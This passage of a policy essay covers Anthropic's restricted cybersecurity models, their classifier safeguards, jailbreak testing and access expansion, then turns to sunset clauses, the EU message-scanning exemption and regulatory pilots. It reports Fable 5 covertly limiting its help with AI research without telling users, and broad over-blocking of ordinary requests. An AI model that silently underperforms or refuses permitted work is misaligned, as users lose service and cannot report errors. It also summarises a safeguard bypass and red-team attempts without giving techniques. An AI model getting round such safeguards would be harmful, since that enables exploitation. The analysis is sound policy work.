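Anthropic published its first results on 22 May, halfway through the 90 days. According to this update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Anthropic had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and reuse. Mythos Preview had flagged 6,202 possible vulnerabilities in them as serious, and reviewers had checked 1,752 of these. About 91% of those checked were real and 62% were serious. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious ones to the projects'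 maintainers, who had patched 75.

Many of those reports were recent, so more patches were likely to follow. But some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they lacked time to write patches. Nearly five months into the project, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) counted 202 fixed vulnerabilities in Anthropic's public ledger, while the company's dashboard showed 421. Anthropic had 26,153 findings in total. Even at the higher count, maintainers were fixing about 84 a month, and at that pace they would need about 26 years to fix them all. Many of the findings are minor, however. Of the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings.

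Organisations with paid staff and control of their own code did much better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Companies using the public model Claude Opus 4.7 patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. A shortage of people to make repairs therefore seems to have held defenders back more than lack of access to Mythos did.

Access was still unequal. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes the original program as limited to a few major technology companies. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency were among those that received access.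 Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need such tools.

Starting with widely used software was sensible because one repair protects everyone who installs it, but it doesn't protect a hospital's own custom programs. Yet each additional organisation given access adds a chance of theft or misuse. If every organisation independently had a 0.1% chance of letting the model be stolen or misused, the overall risk would be about 5% with 50 organisations, 18% with 200 and nearly 100% with 10,000. Most defenders could therefore never safely be given unrestricted access.

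### From one restricted model to two versions

Anthropic wrote on 2 June that it had "yet to develop" the safeguards it needed for general release. A week later it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and called the model's safeguards robust enough. The two statements are easier to reconcile because Anthropic had also written in the 2 June post that safeguards had to be both strong and precise. Fable 5's safeguards were strong, but they got that strength by blocking a great deal of harmless work.

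Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered to existing Glasswing partners without the cybersecurity blocks. Fable 5 uses classifiers to screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model. It redirects these requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 and notifies the user.

The evidence for release came mostly from people trying to defeat these safeguards. Outsiders spent over 1,000 hours on a paid search for universal jailbreaks and found none. Another tester tried harmful single requests, some of them with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none. But the AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first test. Finding none in 1,000 hours also doesn't rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, a rate of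 about one success every 330 hours, and ten full-time attackers would work that many hours within a week. Anthropic acknowledged that it probably could not prevent every jailbreak and aimed to make them slow and costly enough that it could catch them.

Three days after the release, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the order did not explain the security concern in detail. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed the safeguards and got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, demonstrate an exploit. Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same. It still trained a classifier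 that blocked the technique over 99% of the time, and the government lifted the order on 30 June. The classifier also blocked more harmless coding requests, which inconvenienced users in order to stop a technique that, by Anthropic's account, gave attackers no new capability.

Anthropic then widened access in stages.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Who could use it | Main justification |
|---|---|---|---|
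| 7 April | Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations | Defenders needed time; safeguards were not ready |
| 2 June | Glasswing expansion | About 150 more | Attacks on their software could affect millions |
| 9 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The public; existing partners | Tests of the new safeguards |
| 21 August | Mythos 5 inside a code-scanning product | Anthropic's business customers | Users receive findings and patches but cannot direct the model |
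| 6 October | Three tiers of access | Security professionals who qualify | Vetting suited to each team's work |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | The public; organisations that apply | Safeguards for Fable, vetting for Mythos |

The August step best addressed unequal access. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the greatest danger comes from letting users direct the model themselves. A company that receives only a list of flaws in its own code, with suggested repairs, gets most of what it needs for defence but much less that would help an attacker. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) completed the move from selecting partners to accepting applications. Organisations doing cybersecurity or biomedical research can now apply for the less restricted version of the same model.

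### Complaints about blocked requests

Users quickly found that Fable 5 passed ordinary requests to the weaker model. *The Register* titled its report *It blocked us at 'hello'*. Anthropic said the safeguards intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions, but almost all of those interventions could still have been mistakes. If one session in 10,000 involved a real attack and the classifiers intervened in 5% of sessions, at least 499 of every 500 interventions would be in sessions without an attack.

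A separate safeguard, which let Fable 5 limit its help with research on advanced AI without telling the user, caused more anger. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage". Within about a day, Anthropic apologised and promised to make these interventions visible. Willison welcomed the change but wanted the company to drop the restriction altogether. Visible blocks at least let users report mistakes, and without such reports Anthropic would have struggled to learn how often its safeguards were wrong.

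The biology blocks took longer to fix. At launch, Anthropic had deliberately blocked almost all biology questions, including many about everyday health. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic cut biology-related interventions by about 85% in August, after consulting experts and retraining the classifier. Anthropic clearly revised its rules after experience, but the 85% figure measures only how much the change eased restrictions on users. Anthropic said the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful requests, but did not say how many it missed. Professional work in areas such as virology stayed blocked in Fable 5, and researchers had to apply for separate access.

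### Evidence and commercial pressure

Anthropic's head of product management for research told Fortune (2026) that the company released Fable 5 when it did because it had more confidence in its safeguards. It had some grounds for that confidence. In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the problem, and it kept the blocks where it thought the danger was greatest. It also began keeping business customers' Fable and Mythos traffic for 30 days to look for attacks, a policy it said hurt customer relations.

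Anthropic also had strong commercial reasons to release the model widely. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos to 150 organizations across 15 countries* (2026) reports that the company had just disclosed a confidential filing for a possible share listing. Selling its best model to everyone would help that listing. Anthropic later explained that waiting for more precise biology safeguards would have delayed general access by weeks or months, and it preferred to release the model with blocks it knew were too broad.

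The release was therefore both a revision based on evidence and a commercial decision. Evidence largely determined what Fable 5 would refuse to do, while Anthropic's wish to release it quickly probably determined when it came out. A universal jailbreak found in May might well have delayed the launch, but the institute's partial success did not. Anthropic had never said what result would have made it wait, so outsiders cannot tell how close it came to delaying.

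### OpenAI's program and the length of the head start

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly criticised the restricted release of Mythos. On 7 May, a month after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI launched GPT-5.5-Cyber for vetted security teams (Machine Herald, *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.5-Cyber to Vetted Defenders*, 2026). Teams applied through a program called Trusted Access for Cyber. One enrolled user, writing on bubbles.town, considers it similar to Anthropic's later verification program. OpenAI also sold the ordinary GPT-5.5, a strong but less specialised model, to the public. Anthropic moved to much the same two-tier arrangement in June. GPT-5.5's public launch caused no known catastrophe, but this is weak evidence that Anthropic was too cautious in April, since GPT-5.5 was worse than Mythos at exploiting vulnerabilities.

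A head start lasts only until attackers can get a similar model elsewhere. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of trend in April, ordinary progress would have reached its level around November, or between July 2026 and May 2027 using Epoch AI's full interval. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have such models within six to twelve months. By November, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* listed a score of 61% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber on a test of simulated attacks, compared with 29% for Mythos Preview in Epoch AI's data. The two scores come from different tasks, so the comparison is rough, but OpenAI had very probably caught up with Mythos Preview.

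Defenders lose their head start once anyone can download a similarly capable model, because its users can remove the safeguards. They keep it if a rival releases such a model only to vetted users. Suppose defenders fix 100 of 1,000 serious flaws each month, and a downloadable model appears after six months. Restricting access until then leaves attackers 400 flaws to use instead of 1,000. Restricting the original model for longer would do little to stop attackers, who could use the other one, but it would slow defenders who had not qualified for access.

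Anthropic wrote its restriction for Mythos Preview but has kept it for later models, because each new Mythos is more capable than the last. Mythos 5.2 scored 76% on the same kind of test, which is a reasonable ground for restricting it even if Mythos Preview would no longer need the same treatment. But the restriction has no stated end, and a private company decides which security researchers may use its best tools.

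Anthropic already has most of what it needs to review the blocks regularly. When the government objected to Fable 5, the company checked within weeks whether weaker models could do the same things, and it has proposed using that comparison to rate how severe jailbreaks are. Every three months, it could run the same check on the tasks it blocks and publish the results. If a freely downloadable model could do a task just as well, Anthropic would have to lift the block or explain what it still prevented.

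## What temporary laws in other fields have shown

Legislatures wrote expiry dates into laws long before chatbots existed, and regulators in other fields have tried most of the instruments that AI rule-makers now use. These fields provide more evidence than the AI cases about what happens when a deadline arrives, because many more of their deadlines have passed.

### How temporary laws are supposed to help

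Jacob Gersen's *Temporary Legislation* (2007) examines why a legislature might want a law to expire. A temporary law can be identical to a permanent one except for its end date, so the two differ only in what happens if the legislature does nothing. That difference is large because passing any bill takes so much effort.

Elbridge Gerry, a member of the first US Congress, made a similar point in a debate about import duties. Repealing a permanent law normally takes the House, the Senate and the president, so any one of them can preserve it, whereas any one of them can end a temporary law by refusing to renew it. Suppose each supports a law with probability 0.6, independently of the others. A permanent law then survives with probability 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%, while a temporary one is renewed with probability 0.6³, or about 22%.

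Alexander Hamilton thought expiry dates improved decisions. He defended the US Constitution's two-year limit on army funding because Congress would regularly have to reconsider whether to keep an army, and the opposition would have a fixed occasion to warn the public. Gersen adds that later legislators will know more, and a temporary law lets them correct a decision made under the influence of a recent shock. He thinks temporary laws work best against newly recognised risks, and in some fields he would make them the norm.

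He also describes how temporary laws could fail. Each renewal gives well-organised interests another chance to lobby and legislators another chance to extract favours from them. A temporary bill may pass more easily than a permanent one, and legislators may examine it less closely when it comes up for renewal. If both happen, a series of temporary laws could keep a bad policy in place longer than a permanent law would.

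Sofia Ranchordás (2015), in *Innovation Experimentalism in the Age of the Sharing Economy*, recommends experimental rules when regulators cannot predict a product's effects but do not want to wait. These rules go further than an expiry date because regulators try a new legal solution on a small scale for a set period and evaluate it at the end. A city might let Uber drivers work in one district under lighter rules for a year, count the accidents and complaints, and then decide about the other districts.

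An experiment yields little evidence about a technology that is not yet widely on sale. In that case, Ranchordás prefers to delay regulation or use a sunrise clause, under which a rule takes effect only after a set date and once stated conditions hold. The European Commission's first proposal for postponing the AI Act's high-risk duties worked much like a sunrise clause, because it tied their start to the availability of standards. Experimental rules also depend on someone carrying out the evaluation, since without it they differ from ordinary rules only in covering fewer people.

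### How often reviews happen, and what they change

US federal agencies usually publish a proposed rule and take comments before they make it final. In some circumstances they can skip the proposal and issue an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public comments on it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, studied how often agencies skipped the proposal between 2003 and 2010. Its report *Federal Rulemaking* (2012) puts the figure at about 35% of the 568 major rules, such as those with an annual economic effect of $100 million, and 44% of the about 30,000 other rules. Many of the other rules were routine, and not all the rules that skipped the proposal were provisional.

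Agencies that invited comments after issuing a rule did not have to respond to them. GAO thought they were missing an opportunity and asked the White House budget office to issue guidance. According to Government Executive's *Agencies could communicate better during rule-making, GAO says* (2013), the office refused because it thought each agency should decide when and how fully to respond. In a newer study of major rules issued between January 2013 and January 2025, GAO found that agencies had requested comments on 99% of the interim final rules it reviewed and received some on 94%. Agencies therefore nearly always have outside views on a provisional rule, but they have no general deadline for acting on them.

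When agencies do review their rules, the results vary widely. Frazier, in *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI*, an essay for Harvard's JOLT Digest, reports that nine federal agencies analysed more than 1,300 regulations between 2001 and 2006 and changed very few. In a later study of hundreds of reviews, 22 agencies revised, clarified or removed text 90% of the time. Frazier infers that legislators, who review statutes far less often, probably make many mistakes too. The 90% figure is weak support for this, because agencies choose some of the rules they review and probably start with those they already want to change. The figure also includes clarifications, which may not change a rule's effect.

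Colorado passed the first general sunset law for state agencies in 1976, and most other American states followed within a few years, though several later repealed or suspended their laws. The number of agencies that closed is a poor measure of what sunset reviews achieved, because legislators can also change an agency's powers when they renew it.

Kysar (2011), a legal scholar, doubts that sunset provisions tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. The USA PATRIOT Act, which expanded surveillance after the attacks of September 2001, is a partial counterexample. Congress argued fiercely over renewing its temporary provisions, extended them for three months in late 2005 and renewed most of them in March 2006. *Vermeule on Emergency Lawmaking*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, points out that the renewal added privacy protections. Critics could bargain for those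 protections because the government needed Congress to act. By contrast, the 1994 ban on certain assault weapons lapsed after ten years without Congress having to vote to end it, although some members had proposed making it permanent.

### The EU's exemption for scanning messages

The European Union has extended a provisional rule that lets companies scan private messages for child sexual abuse. Some email and messaging companies compare users' images with digital fingerprints of known abuse images. Some also use AI to find new images, or to spot conversations in which an adult is grooming a child. In December 2020, these services came under the EU's ePrivacy Directive, which forbids companies to monitor messages without consent. In July 2021, legislators passed an exemption so that companies could keep scanning voluntarily until there was a permanent law. The exemption was due to expire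 in August 2024, but legislators still hadn't agreed on a permanent law, so they extended it to 3 April 2026.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who advises EU institutions on privacy, objected to the exemption in 2020 and again in 2024. The exemption did not specify a legal basis for scanning under the GDPR and had no effective safeguards against indiscriminate scanning. Legislators had fixed neither problem by February 2026, when the supervisor raised both again in *Opinion 7/2026*. The Council's November 2025 position on the permanent law would have removed the exemption's expiry date.

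Unlike China's interim measures on generative AI, the exemption required companies and governments to gather evidence. Companies had to report each year on what they scanned and how often they made mistakes, and governments had to supply statistics on victims and convictions. The resulting data, presented in the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025), were poor. Five companies reported for 2023 and 2024. None used the standard form, which the Commission had adopted only in November 2024, and each calculated errors in its own way.

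| Company | Error rate reported for 2024 | What it counted as an error |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.54% (10 of 1,834) | A flagged item that a human reviewer rejected |
| Meta | 0.12% (1,800 of 1.5 million) | An item restored after a user appealed |
| Yubo | 13% | A case flagged as grooming on which moderators took no action |
| LinkedIn | 0% (none of none) | A successful appeal against an account restriction |
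| Microsoft | None | It had too little data to calculate a rate |

Meta's error rate depends on how many people appeal. If users challenged only one in ten mistaken decisions, the true rate would be 1.2%, or about 18,000 items. German police see a much higher share of unusable reports. Almost half of those they receive through an American clearing house are not relevant under criminal law, according to Meister (2026) in *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch*. The police and the companies measure different things, since a photograph can break a platform's rules without breaking German law. But a legislator who saw only the company figures would get a very incomplete picture.

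Many governments sent the Commission their data late, and some sent only part of it or none. The Commission could not say reliably how many children the scanning had helped to identify. It called the data "insufficient to provide a definitive answer" on whether the exemption struck the right balance between child protection and privacy, but saw no sign that the balance was wrong. Three weeks later it proposed extending the exemption by two years. The digital rights group EDRi (2024) had already complained that the data in the Commission's first report did not support its conclusion that scanning had helped to identify a significant number of victims.

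Extending the exemption on weak evidence may still have been reasonable. According to the Commission's data, governments identified thousands of children and companies removed millions of images, and even a modest contribution from scanning could matter a great deal to the victims. But after four years of the exemption, legislators knew little more about whether its benefits outweighed its harms than they could have guessed at the start.

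The European Parliament first voted 458 to 103 for a shorter extension, to August 2027, according to European Interest's *Parliament supports extending voluntary online child sexual abuse rules*. Parliament and the Council could not agree on terms, partly because Parliament wanted judicial review of the scanning, according to Telecompaper's *European Parliament wants encrypted comms excluded in new ePrivacy derogation proposal*. Parliament voted against an extension in late March, and the exemption expired on 3 April.

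German police had predicted a drastic fall in reports. Meister found that in June they were still receiving more than 10,000 a month, slightly fewer than before. The police could not link this small drop to the expiry, because the numbers often fluctuate. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap had announced that they would continue scanning, and some companies did so on other legal grounds, such as their own terms of service. *Immediate child protection online is essential but EPP continues fighting*, a statement by the EPP Group, the largest in Parliament, put the loss at up to 55,000 reports a day. That seems hard to reconcile with the German figures, although they cover only one country and less than three months. The exemption expired as planned, but the ban that returned had little effect on several of the largest companies.

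In July the Council sent Parliament a new exemption under a different voting rule. Parliament needed an absolute majority of 360 members to reject or amend the text, according to the European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse* (2026). If neither side had reached 360, the Council's version would have become law, restoring the exemption that deadlock had ended in April.

Parliament did find a majority for one change. The version it adopted on 9 July excludes end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read (European Parliament, *Temporary derogation from the ePrivacy directive*, 2026). The Council accepted this on 23 July because it wanted to restore the exemption without delay, according to CADE's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection*. The change seems to have resulted more from that bargaining than from anything in the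 companies' reports. The new exemption lasts until 3 April 2028. Negotiators were still working on the permanent law in July, more than four years after the Commission proposed it, and the EU does not appear to have adopted it since.

### What makes a pilot informative

The EU collected plenty of data, but it had not settled in advance how to count an error or what result would justify renewal. A pilot needs both settled before it starts, because people can nearly always find something encouraging afterwards. If researchers measure 20 unrelated outcomes and the product affects none of them, there is still a 64% chance that at least one will pass the usual 5% test of statistical significance.

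A pilot also needs a comparison group. Reports of grooming involving the EU rose from about 7,700 in 2022 to 106,000 in 2024, while the number of images, videos and other files in reports fell from 5.2 million to 2.7 million. The exemption allowed scanning throughout, so other causes must explain most of these changes. Researchers who only compared the years before and after a rule could mistake similar swings for its effects. A lottery avoids much of this problem. If it selects half of the qualified applicants to start now and the other half to start a year later, researchers can compare the two groups over the same months.

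The number of cases needed depends on how rare the harm is. Suppose 10% of patients normally have a problem and officials want to know whether an AI tool doubles that rate. They need about 200 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the 5% significance level. If the normal rate is 1%, they need about 2,300 in each group.

Someone with no stake in a trial's result should measure it. In Utah's prescription pilot, the doctors who judged the AI's decisions worked for the company selling it. Outside evaluators should also have the right to publish their findings, including when a trial fails.

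Regulatory sandboxes have particular trouble meeting these standards because companies volunteer for them. Suppose a market has 40 careful companies, whose products harm 1% of users, and 60 careless ones, whose products harm 5%, for an average rate of 3.4% across companies. Careful companies have less to fear from supervision, so suppose they make up 90% of the sandbox's participants. The regulator would see a rate of 1.4% and, if it relaxed the rule for everyone, would get more than twice as much harm as it expected. A lottery among applicants would not solve this, since few careless companies apply. The regulator could inspect a random sample of companies outside the sandbox, or extend the relaxed rule only to companies that accept the same supervision.

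The EU's scanning data have a similar gap. Five companies reported to the Commission, but the American clearing house also received reports from companies that did not, so the five may not have been typical.

Sandbox participants often want confidentiality, and they may disclose more to a regulator who promises it. But secrecy prevents legislators and other companies from learning from failed tests. If ten companies test similar products, four withdraw after problems and the regulator publishes only the completed tests, readers will see six successes out of six. The regulator can keep source code and business plans secret while publishing how many companies applied and withdrew, how many people used each product and what harm they suffered. The OECD's sandbox toolkit advises participants and regulators to agree on data and indicators beforehand, and they could agree on publication at the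 same time.

### Sunset clauses in AI law

In the Lawfare article *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, Dickinson and Frazier (2025) argue that a sunset clause shifts the burden of proof. If a state law requiring companies to audit their AI systems had such a clause, the law's supporters would have to show after a few years that audits had reduced risk. Frazier also thinks AI regulation is young enough for legislators to build in expiry dates before companies and officials settle into habits.

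Frazier would combine sunset clauses with sunrise clauses, so that a rule starts only when officials are able to enforce it. His example is California's privacy agency, which missed its deadlines for writing rules, and a court then delayed enforcement. He also accepts that sunset clauses have often disappointed. Legislators may promise a review to win over doubters, then make the law permanent without reviewing it properly. He suggests that lawmakers set clear criteria in the law and ask university AI law centres to serve as independent evaluators.

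Dickinson and Frazier doubt that American legislators will do this, because voters reward visible action more than patient revision. They would rely mainly on courts applying general doctrines, such as negligence and defamation, with narrow temporary statutes to fill gaps. Courts learn from real disputes, and judges don't have to predict what AI will look like in five years. But courts hear only about harms that somebody notices and can afford to sue over. A job applicant may never find out that faulty software rejected her, so the disagreement over temporary statutes still matters for harms like hers.

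The most serious objection to temporary laws is that a protection can disappear when legislators disagree about details. Most members of the European Parliament had voted for some extension of the scanning exemption, and it expired anyway. The damage could be much worse if the expired law had, for example, prevented the release of dangerous models. According to Gersen's history, by the mid-1770s most colonial legislatures in America had standing committees that reported on temporary laws due for renewal. Such a committee keeps laws from expiring through neglect, but it doesn't prevent deadlock. To deal with deadlock, a law could continue for one extra six-month period if the legislature has not voted by the deadline, with a guaranteed vote during that time. Where even a short gap could cause irreversible harm, a review clause with a compulsory vote is safer than a sunset clause.

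Renewals also attract lobbyists, as Gersen warns, though the total amount of lobbying need not rise. Suppose a law costs an industry 10 million dollars a year, and lobbying can improve the odds of defeating it by ten percentage points. If there is a single vote on a ten-year law, that lobbying is worth 10 million. If there are five votes, each deciding the next two years, it is worth 2 million per vote, which is the same total. The greater danger is that a small charity can afford one campaign but not five. Longer terms reduce that disadvantage, as does a public evaluation that the charity can quote instead of paying for its own research. But Hamilton argued that an interest group would find it harder to keep a bad coalition together through several votes than through one. Gersen considers this plausible but unproven.

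Companies may object that they cannot plan investments around a law that might soon expire. Ginsburg et al., in the University of Chicago Law Review, count the expense of switching twice, once when the law begins and again when it ends, as a cost of temporary law. A compliance system that costs 100 and lasts ten years costs 10 a year, but if the law ends after two years, the system has cost 50 a year. Permanent laws carry this risk too. Colorado's AI Act had no comparable trial period, and legislators replaced it before it applied. A temporary law can offer more certainty than that if its first term is long enough for companies to recover their main costs and the legislature must decide on renewal a year before the law expires. Legislators could also reserve short terms for duties that are cheap to start and stop, such as reporting incidents.

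Finally, legislators may renew a law without examining it. Utah moved the expiry date of its AI law in 2025, when it had almost no pilot results. Legislators did scrutinize the PATRIOT Act before renewing it in 2006, but that followed a national controversy, which most technical rules will never attract. A legislature could instead provide in advance that a law can be renewed for a full term only after an independent evaluator has published an assessment. Without one, legislators could extend the law once, for no more than six months. A later majority could repeal that limit, because legislatures can rarely bind their successors, but it would have to vote openly to renew the law without an assessment.
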